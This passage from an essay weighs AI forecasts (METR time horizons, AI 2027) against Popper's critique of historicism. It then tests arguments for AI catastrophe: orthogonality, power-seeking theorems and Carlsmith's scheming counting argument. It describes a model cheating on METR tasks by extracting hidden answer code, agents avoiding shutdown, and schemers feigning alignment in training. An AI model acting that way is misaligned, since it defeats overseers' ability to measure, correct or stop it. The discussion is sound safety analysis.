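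A scaling law is a conditional prediction that if a developer trains a certain kind of model with a given number of parameters on a given amount of data, its loss will be close to the value the formula gives. Researchers can test it by fitting the formula to small models and predicting the loss of a larger one before they train it. But the estimates assume a fixed model design, training method and kind of data, and a change in any of these may require new estimates. They are also less reliable far outside the range of sizes that anyone has tried.

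A scaling law is not enough to predict when superintelligence will arrive. It predicts a model's loss, but not whether anybody will pay for the chips, just as the law about threads does not predict whether anybody will hang a weight on one. A forecaster also needs evidence about future spending and a second law that connects loss with the abilities of a superintelligence. No such law has been tested, so forecasters have turned to measuring abilities directly and extrapolating from those measurements.

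### How METR measures time horizons

The most influential of these measurements comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. They found that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

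METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

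p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2 whatever β is. If h is four hours and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the system works on it, which is usually a much shorter time. METR estimates it from self-contained tasks whose answers a program can check. The people doing these tasks have no more background knowledge than a new employee, so they probably take longer than someone familiar with the work. The horizon can be far shorter in other fields. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen,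 and a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January revision of the measurements, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic had released this model on 24 November 2025. Suppose we want to know when a model will have a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That is 10,020 minutes, so the number of doublings needed is:

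log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 4.97

METR gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data goes. Multiplying each by 4.97 and counting from the release date gives these results:

| Data from | Doubling time | Days needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 976 | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 650 | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 440 | February 2027 |

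The dates are almost 18 months apart, although they all start from the same model. The uncertainty in that model's horizon, for which METR's confidence interval is 170 to 729 minutes, matters less than the choice of doubling time. With the middle doubling time, the two ends of the interval give January 2028 and April 2027, nine months apart.

To choose between the rows, we have to decide which past period the next few years will resemble. We can't do this from the graph alone, because we would need to know why progress sped up. One possible reason is that developers began spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If they started from a small base, they could increase this spending faster than their total spending for a few years, but not once it made up a large part of the total. In that case, the 88.6-day doubling time would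 depend on spending growth that was about to slow. If progress sped up because AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, the doubling time could get even shorter.

The extrapolation to 167 hours also goes far beyond the tasks tested, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours, according to a March note on statistical methods by METR (2026). METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or longer. A system that completes half of all month-long software tasks would not be a superintelligence by the usual definition. Anyone who treats a 167-hour horizon as a step towards superintelligence also needs a premise about how much more is required, which the horizon data does not provide.

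### Later measurements

METR also reported in the March note that it had mistakenly fitted its curves with an extra term that made them too shallow. Removing the term cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If we take the full 20% off Claude Opus 4.5, the month-long task is another third of a doubling away, which delays the dates in the table by one to two months. The choice of tasks can make more difference. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the gap merely reflected the estimate's sensitivity to a few tasks.

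In May 2026 METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

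On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger set of measurements, which added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results bear on the condition behind the trend, because developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer.

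OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed real internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

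In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from figures like these that METR's graph, and forecasts that extend it, greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He is right about the level of ability. In October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas METR had given Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in the spring. His case that the forecasts overestimate growth is weaker, at least at lower success rates. By October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were comparable, the length they could manage at a given low success rate had more than doubled in about seven months, which is roughly the pace METR found for the period since 2019, or somewhat faster. Naam instead compared growth at an 80% success rate from June to October, and found it far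 slower than the forecasts implied.

### Chips, power, money, labour and permission

Following Popper, we can ask what would make the trend in time horizons disappear. Developers need more and better chips, and a war or an export ban could cut off the supply. They also need suitable training data and enough electricity, which requires power stations and grid connections that are slow to build. Finally, they need money, and spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. For example, a developer that spent $1 billion on one training run and tripled the amount every year would be spending $177 trillion after 11 years, more than the whole world now produces in a year. Progress could continue after spending levelled off, but only if something else made up for it.

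Research labour is the condition that has recently changed most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and that it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain.

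Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this acceleration would imply for researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to account for all the acceleration. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, researchers have to get three from better methods, which means improving methods three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

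Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. Tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff had reported working about 12 times as fast with the newest internal model. But these answers came from informal polls, and METR regarded them as very weak evidence, so their agreement with Cotra's estimate does not confirm much.

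Popper allowed that the conditions a trend depends on may themselves be trends. AI progress depends on the speed of research, which in turn partly depends on how good AI is at helping with it. This loop can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Cotra writes in her subtitle that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, so she states the condition along with the date.

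METR saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Outsiders are less able to judge because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later years look faster.

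The last condition is that governments and companies allow training to continue. Governments could forbid the training of more powerful systems, and companies could choose to stop, as OpenAI did for a time with some of its training in 2026. Unlike the other conditions, this one can be changed on purpose, partly in response to the forecast itself. A forecaster who convinces a government that superintelligence is a year away may give it a reason to step in, whereas predicting a chip shortage does not cause one.

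### AI 2027 and its updates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027. This is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group has relied heavily on METR's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

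The story treats the trend as conditional. It has two endings, which depend on whether the leading American company races on or slows down after finding signs that its AI is misaligned, so permission is an explicit condition, at least from that point. A companion forecast treats the supply of computing power as a trend that needs its own support. Other conditions are less visible because a story has to follow one course of events, and this one mostly leaves out the shortages, recessions and wars that would delay progress. The story's title has also spread much further than its qualifications.

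The group revised its forecasts during 2026, and its April update used a doubling time of four to four and a half months for METR's horizons, close to the middle row of the table above. One of the 2026 updates states openly that its dates assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government ban would not refute this forecast, because the forecast does not cover a world with a ban. Deriving the probability of superintelligence by a given year from the forecast also requires an estimate of how likely it is that only technical limits will hold developers back.

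It is unclear, however, whether a shortage of investors counts as a technical limit. If superintelligence does not arrive by the predicted date, a defender of the forecast could point to a cancelled data centre or a cautious company and say that progress was slower than was feasible. To prevent this, the forecasters could say beforehand what growth in spending and computing power they assume. If that growth occurred and the predicted abilities did not appear, the forecast would have failed.

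Some of the most alarmed commentators also name conditions that the trends depend on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects that very rapid progress would probably kill everyone. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) But he says that people could stop the laboratories, the laboratories could choose to stop, the estimates could be wrong, or progress could run into a bottleneck. Unlike Popper's historicist, Mowshowitz can imagine these possibilities, but he is still frightened because he doubts that any of them will happen in time.

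### Does anyone believe in an absolute trend?

Marcuse doubted that anyone held the doctrine Popper attacked, and the same doubt applies to the belief in absolute trends. In *Historical Laws* he complained that Popper gave few references, and he also suspected a political motive. He thought Popper was really opposing the idea that society might need a change in its whole structure, and that the attack on historicism was ultimately a struggle against the actual course of history.

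Even if Marcuse was right about Popper's motive, that would not affect the argument about trends. The complaint about the target is more serious. Mill warned in *A System of Logic* against relying on a regularity far beyond the times, places and circumstances in which people had observed it, so a defender of Mill can fairly say that he knew the difference between a trend and a law. Popper's best reply is that Mill forgot the warning when he wrote about progress, but that would show only that Mill was inconsistent, not that he believed in absolute trends.

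Much the same is true of AI forecasters. Kurzweil comes nearest to believing in an absolute trend, and even he grants that S-curves level off. Altman's "unstoppable" suggests an absolute trend, but it is one word in an essay, and he has since supported calls to slow AI development. Bostrom, Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all name conditions that the trends depend on. METR does not claim that exponential growth will last either. It fits an exponential because that matches the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It avoids an S-curve because the data show no sign of slowing so far, so tiny differences in them would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These reasons support using an exponential to describe the past, but METR would need a different kind of reason to expect the next five years to look the same.

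If hardly anyone believes in absolute trends, the charge of historicism fails against most current forecasters. Popper's test supports a weaker criticism of them. They can say what would stop the trend, but they have no tested law for predicting how long chips, money, research and permission will last, or how progress will respond when one of them changes. Their dates are extrapolations in Jordan's sense, and deserve more trust for next year than for 2035. The mistake Popper described is easier to make when someone later repeats a forecast's date without its conditions.

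## Whether the step from superintelligence to catastrophe rests on laws

Even if somebody builds a superintelligence in 2027, as the forecasters predict, it does not follow that everyone will die. That conclusion needs a further premise connecting the two events. In the thread example, the connection is the law that a thread breaks under any load above its characteristic weight. Scientists have derived statements about worldwide catastrophe from tested laws before, once to rule a catastrophe out and once to warn of one.

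### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some of the physicists developing the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy. If this energy heated the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation that ruled this out in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The wartime physicists probably used a similar argument, though it may not have been identical.

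The calculation compares how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy, mainly through light that its electrons give off and that escapes through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss at some temperature. The laws are those of nuclear reactions and radiation, and the initial conditions include the density of nitrogen in the air and the energy of the bomb.

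Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed a rate that was almost certainly too high. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although near 100 billion degrees the margin was less than a factor of three. This method can produce a firm conclusion from incomplete knowledge if we know which way each error would push the answer. The three physicists still asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

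None of the roughly 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere has ignited it. Our survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be here to report an ignition, but physicists have tested the relevant laws in many other ways. They can also use these laws to work out the conditions under which a catastrophe would happen. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if they contained 20 times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

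### Chlorofluorocarbons and ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. These gases are so unreactive that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 175 to 220 nanometres can do it, but little light below about 290 nanometres gets through the ozone layer to the surface, as a diagram by Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, illustrates. The gases therefore last long enough to drift up to between 20 and 40 kilometres, where the light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

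Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction gives back the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. Chemists had already measured how fast these reactions go.

The initial conditions were that the world was producing about 800,000 tonnes of the two main gases a year and that no other process removed them quickly. Molina and Rowland calculated that a molecule would last 40 to 150 years, and that if production stayed constant, the amount in the air would rise to between 10 and 30 times its level at the time. They concluded that the chlorine would destroy a significant amount of ozone, but did not calculate exactly how much.

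In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons was the cause, and reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles made the losses so large. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and had warned that chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine reacted with particles. Using known laws, they had correctly predicted that chlorine from these gases would destroy ozone, but they could not predict where the worst losses would occur or how bad they would be. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a note on Rowland and Molina's work, reports that governments adopted a convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed to control emissions in 1987. The effects of constant production were therefore never observed.

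Scientists could study each step of these arguments without risking the catastrophe. The argument about AI also has steps, and it relies mainly on three general statements: almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, most goals give an AI reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and training does not reliably give an AI the goal its developers intend.

### Almost any goal can accompany high intelligence

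Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* reproduces his 2012 wording.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the orthogonality thesis in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine a person who can feed a family only by selling tiny titanium cubes, and who therefore works out how to make them efficiently, however dull the work is. Another mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, making cubes for no further reason. It might keep making cubes even if it got full marks in an ethics exam.

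This is an argument that a certain kind of mind is possible, and it isn't a generalisation from observed AI systems. It resembles an existence proof in mathematics, but nobody has defined "mind" and "goal" precisely enough to prove it as a theorem. It also assumes that the same planning ability can serve different goals. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a particular system to represent.

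We can infer very little about how often something happens from the fact that it is possible. The laws of mechanics allow the molecules in a glass of lukewarm water to move so that an ice cube forms in the middle, but nobody expects to see it happen. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* claims only that a paperclip-making AI and a nice AI are both possible designs. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that we cannot infer from the thesis how hard it is to create an AI with a given goal.

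*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from this modest claim to a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation and that alignment is therefore extremely unlikely. The modest claim answers people who think any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover morality and act on it, but it gives no reason to expect a particular training method to produce a bad goal.

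### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an AI reasons to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Similarly, a chess player, a charity and a drug gang can all use more money, and none of them can achieve much after being shut down. The claim began as an informal generalisation about planning agents, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) formalised part of it.

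Their agent acts in a finite Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states and actions in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that maximizes its expected discounted reward.

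Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state s as the average reward it could achieve from there, over a range of possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

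The theorems also require a symmetry in the environment: relabelling some states must turn the set of futures open after one action into part of the set open after the other. Under these assumptions, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if any reward function's numbers are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the other one.

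For example, suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off permanently or carry on and choose one of three other states to stay in permanently. Assume that it is so patient that only the final state matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. "Off" has the highest reward in 6 of them, and carrying on is optimal in the other 18. With 99 alternatives to "off", carrying on would be optimal in 99% of the arrangements. An impatient agent might choose differently, because reaching a good state could take too long.

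The mathematics is sound, but the theorems do not cover training. They describe optimal behaviour for shuffled reward functions, and developers do not choose rewards by shuffling. A trained network need not be optimal or pursue the reward used to train it. Training could produce an assistant that stops when told to, even if only a few of the shuffled reward functions would make stopping optimal. The theorems also leave out other people, so they do not show that an agent would need to kill anyone to keep its options open.

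In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved similar results for many non-optimal decision-makers whose parameters can be changed to redirect them towards different outcomes. Applying these results to a real system still requires knowing which parameters training is likely to produce. Turner has since criticized some arguments for AI catastrophe. Under the name TurnTrout, he wrote that alignment research is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas", and he mainly criticized counting arguments.

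Instrumental convergence is a theorem about certain ideal agents and a plausible generalisation about other agents that plan. It applies best to an AI that has a long-term goal, needs more resources to achieve it, and can get them without giving up too much. An AI whose only aim is to answer a question within the next minute has much less reason to seek more resources.

### Whether training instils the intended goal

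Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about training by comparing it to evolution. Evolution "trained" our ancestors to seek energy-rich foods, and we now like ice cream, which did not exist then. Aliens watching our ancestors millions of years ago could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will likewise be unable to predict what an AI will want once it is clever enough to create options it never had in training. Quirk mostly accepts the argument but doubts that an AI will necessarily be creative enough to invent such options.

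*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects to basing a premise this important on an analogy with evolution. The objection has some merit, because other analogies lead to different conclusions. People who bred dogs for friendliness, for example, mostly got friendly dogs. Like dog breeders, developers can notice unwanted behaviour and keep training, but like evolution, they select for behaviour without designing the mechanism that produces it. Without a law to establish which resemblance matters, we can't infer from either analogy what a superintelligence would want.

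The claim also has some direct evidence, such as a game-playing agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, which its trainers had always put there. This evidence supports an empirical generalisation that training sometimes instils the wrong goal when the right and wrong goals lead to the same behaviour in training. The argument for catastrophe also requires the error to survive attempts to correct it, appear in a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and give that system a reason to do so. The standard method of training is gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its output. Yudkowsky and Soares assert in their supplement that the only preferences gradient descent makes especially easy to instil are "complex, weird, and unintended ones". A well-tested law to that effect would support much of the argument,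 but the evidence so far consists of particular cases and the analogy with evolution.

Some critics doubt that a trained system has a goal of the required kind. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, distinguish "goal realism", the view that a goal inside the system explains its behaviour, from "goal reductionism", the view that "goal" is only our label for a pattern of behaviour. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, the frog eats either way. Belrose and Pope conclude that selection only needs to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

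But the difference matters if somebody starts flicking black beads past the frog, and we can ask what the frog will do then without believing it has a precise inner goal. A reductionist about goals still has to predict how a superintelligence would behave in situations absent from its training, and Belrose and Pope list this among the major open questions.

They also describe a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the plan that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. A larger search would probably find plans that fool the second program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital into cancelling operations. The example shows how an inner objective can produce nonsense instead of a plan for taking power, but it is less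 reassuring about systems that developers train to complete long tasks in the real world, because those systems fail if their plans are nonsense.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to derive their thesis from laws of this kind. They divide aspects of the future into "easy calls", which we can predict with confidence, and "hard calls", which we cannot. For them, the outcome of a war between humanity and a superintelligence is an easy call, but the weapons the superintelligence would use are a hard call. They also consider it an easy call that a superintelligence would leave no survivors. Quirk lists their other examples of easy calls, including that your next lottery ticket will lose and that the chess program Stockfish will beat you.

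A lottery that draws six numbers from 59 has 45,057,474 possible combinations. We can use that count to calculate the probability of each combination because we know how the operator's machine works and that it makes them all equally likely.

We know how strong the chess program Stockfish is from a huge number of games, and we know that it is designed to win. This supports the claim that a superintelligence would defeat us if it tried, although even Stockfish would lose to a decent player if it started without its queen and both rooks. A superintelligence's starting resources would depend on what people let it control. But chess does not support the claim that a superintelligence would try to defeat us, because Stockfish's programmers chose its goal, whereas it is an open question what goal a superintelligence would have.

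Easy calls can also fail. The book's example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a plane crash in 1972. It is still reasonable to expect a person in a plane crash to die, because the record of many other crashes supports that expectation. No such record exists for superintelligences.

The ice cube is the example closest to a law of nature, and Quirk suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares chose it to suggest the degree of confidence we have in such a law. If we put 20 grams of ice at 0°C into 200 grams of water at 80°C, heat flows from the water to the ice until all the ice melts. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules, so melting all of it takes 20 × 334 = 6,680 joules. Cooling a gram of water by one degree releases about 4.18 joules, so the water could release 200 × 4.18 × 80 ≈ 66,900 joules before reaching 0°C, about ten times the amount required.

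Statistical mechanics explains why we can ignore the individual molecules. A microstate is an exact specification of the position and velocity of every molecule. The entropy S of the glass depends on the number W of microstates that would look the same to us:

S = k ln W

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Melting the ice raises the total entropy by about 5.3 joules per degree, so it multiplies W by e^(5.3/k), or about e^(3.8 × 10²³). The ice has therefore melted in nearly all the microstates with the same total energy.

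This count would be useless if molecules tended to move towards the rare microstates. Physicists have two good reasons for weighting microstates as they do. The laws of motion preserve the volume of any set of microstates as it evolves, so a large set of starting points cannot all end up in a tiny region. Predictions that use this weighting have also passed experimental tests for more than a century.

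The power-seeking theorems are the closest counterpart in the argument about AI to the physicist's statistical reasoning about molecules. They consider shuffled versions of a reward function instead of microstates, and most of these versions favour keeping options open. The motion of the molecules justifies the physicist's weighting of microstates, but nothing in the training of an AI corresponds to the shuffling. Developers know how gradient descent adjusts each parameter, but not what goals, if any, the trained system will have, and nobody has shown that nearly all training runs lead to the same kind of goals.

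### Counting goals

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, which Belrose and Pope quote, sets out an argument meant to fill this gap by counting goals. It considers AI systems that might pretend to be aligned during training so that they can gain power later, which Carlsmith calls schemers. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until it is free to pursue it. More kinds of schemer than of non-schemer can therefore earn high reward, so, according to the argument, we should expect training to select a schemer, other things equal.

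Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network that generalises has to treat new examples correctly, whereas one that memorises its training examples can do anything with new ones. Far more possible networks memorise than generalise, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that memorise.

They apply this to an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 additions of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible additions and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways of assigning a sum to every addition while getting the 992 training examples right is:

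19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these assignments get nearly every new addition wrong, but the network learned to do additions it had not seen. Networks can also generalise badly. When other researchers rewarded a network for failing on new examples, they found versions that classified the training data almost perfectly but did about as well as chance on the new examples. Many of these versions were close to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of the new examples right.

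Both counting arguments use the principle of indifference, under which every possibility gets the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates what is wrong with this principle using the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn with its corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is chosen at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

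The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random from the whole disc. Likewise, the proportion of possible goals that are friendly to humans depends on how we list the goals, and only facts about training can give us a reason to prefer one list over another.

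In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to the creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful. That argument fails because evolution keeps small changes that work and builds on them, rather than picking proteins at random. Useful proteins can therefore be common among its products even if they are very rare among all possible proteins.

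Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds what he calls the hazy counting argument more convincing than the strict version. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a reason to think training would avoid them, scheming deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope answer that one could have argued the same about memorisation. This weakens the hazy argument, but its conclusion is much more modest than the strict version's. Someone who gave memorisation substantial weight before seeing any results would not have been foolish, since it was a common problem and researchers developed techniques to prevent it. Nobody yet knows whether equally good techniques exist for preventing scheming.

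The parody is also limited because its new additions were of the same kind as the training examples, and developers could mark the network's answers immediately. A schemer would behave well on every test of this sort and badly only when it could get away with it. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks which do well in training usually also do well on somewhat different data, but this evidence comes from networks that were not trying to pass a test. Selection can outweigh the number of possible schemers only if they behave differently from honest systems during training. If they behave identically, something else has to determine which of them results, such as which is easier for gradient descent to reach. Belrose and Pope think current evidence on this favours honest systems, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little,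 whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* defended a weaker use of counting, arguing that friendly minds make up a tiny share of almost any list of possible minds unless we build a preference for them into the list. The essay's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and replied that very few of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Plenty of such animals have legs, the author argued, because the process that produced them favoured legs.

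The commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, a figure meant only as an illustration, and raised it to about 50%, also for illustration, after allowing for the effects of training. Nearly all the disagreement about such an estimate would concern what training does, which we cannot learn by counting possible networks. Counting does show that we need some reason to expect a friendly superintelligence, but it does not let us predict an unfriendly one as safely as we can predict that an ice cube will melt.

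### Systems that settle down

The ice cube example also counts against Popper's claim that long-term prophecies follow from scientific predictions only in systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. A glass of hot water with ice in it loses heat to the room, changes from minute to minute and never returns to its earlier state, yet we can predict that the ice will melt.

Like the prediction about the planets drifting towards the sun, the prediction that the ice cube will melt is sound because it rests on tested laws, and people have watched countless ice cubes melt. The same kind of process has to recur in some glass, even if the state of this particular glass never does. For superintelligence, meeting this amended requirement would mean finding other cases in which people have tested the same laws, which is still hard.

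The amended requirement also leaves out that some systems, unlike the solar system, can be predicted without precise knowledge of where they start. An astronomer who gets the Moon's position slightly wrong will predict the wrong path for an eclipse, but a cook who is wrong about where the ice cube is in the glass will still be right that it melts, because the different starting points all lead to the same equilibrium, a state in which nothing further changes. In such a system, the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Economists similarly predict that if new firms can enter a trade freely, unusually high profits will attract competitors until those profits disappear, even if nobody can say which firms will enter or when.

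Extinction has one property of an equilibrium, because a species that has reached it stays there. Yudkowsky and Soares use this when they call it easy to predict that humanity will fail to survive at some point if developers keep building more powerful AI. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 1% in every year that humanity has survived so far. The chance of lasting 500 years is then:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

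We cannot predict the year of extinction, but extinction is almost certain in the long run if the yearly risk stays high enough for long enough. Its permanence alone does not make it almost certain. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year because people learn from experience, the yearly risks add up to at most 2%, however long we wait, and humanity will probably survive for good. Whether the risk stays high enough depends on how fast people learn to make AI safe compared with how fast AI becomes more powerful.

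### Large-scale forecasts

In section 11 of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper described how historicists defend what they call large-scale forecasts. They admit that society is too complicated for the precise predictions astronomers make. But they think the broad course of history is still predictable, and that the scope and importance of such forecasts make up for their vagueness. They consider detailed predictions about the next few years less reliable and less valuable.

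Yudkowsky and Soares likewise claim to know the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. A forecast can leave out most of the details without being vague. "The ice will be gone in ten minutes" doesn't describe how any molecule will move, but anyone can check it by looking in the glass. "Everyone will die" is just as clear, except that it gives no deadline.

The historicists' defence confuses the importance of a forecast with the evidence for it. A forecast of revolution was no more likely to be true because a revolution would change millions of lives. Quirk avoids this mistake by arguing that it doesn't matter whether the probability that a superintelligence would decide to destroy humanity is 10%, 50% or 90%, since any of these would be reason enough not to build one.

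## Testing the claim before superintelligence exists

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so nobody has seen what one would do. If somebody builds one and everyone survives, that will disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, but if building one kills everyone, nobody will be left to confirm it.

The thesis therefore meets Popper's requirement that some possible observation would refute it, but building a superintelligence to test it would be reckless while there is a serious chance that the thesis is true. The physicists who ruled out the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere could study fusion and radiation without setting one off. A safe test of the thesis about AI would likewise have to use weaker systems, and target a premise of the argument that experiments on those systems could show to be false.

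### One caterpillar or many

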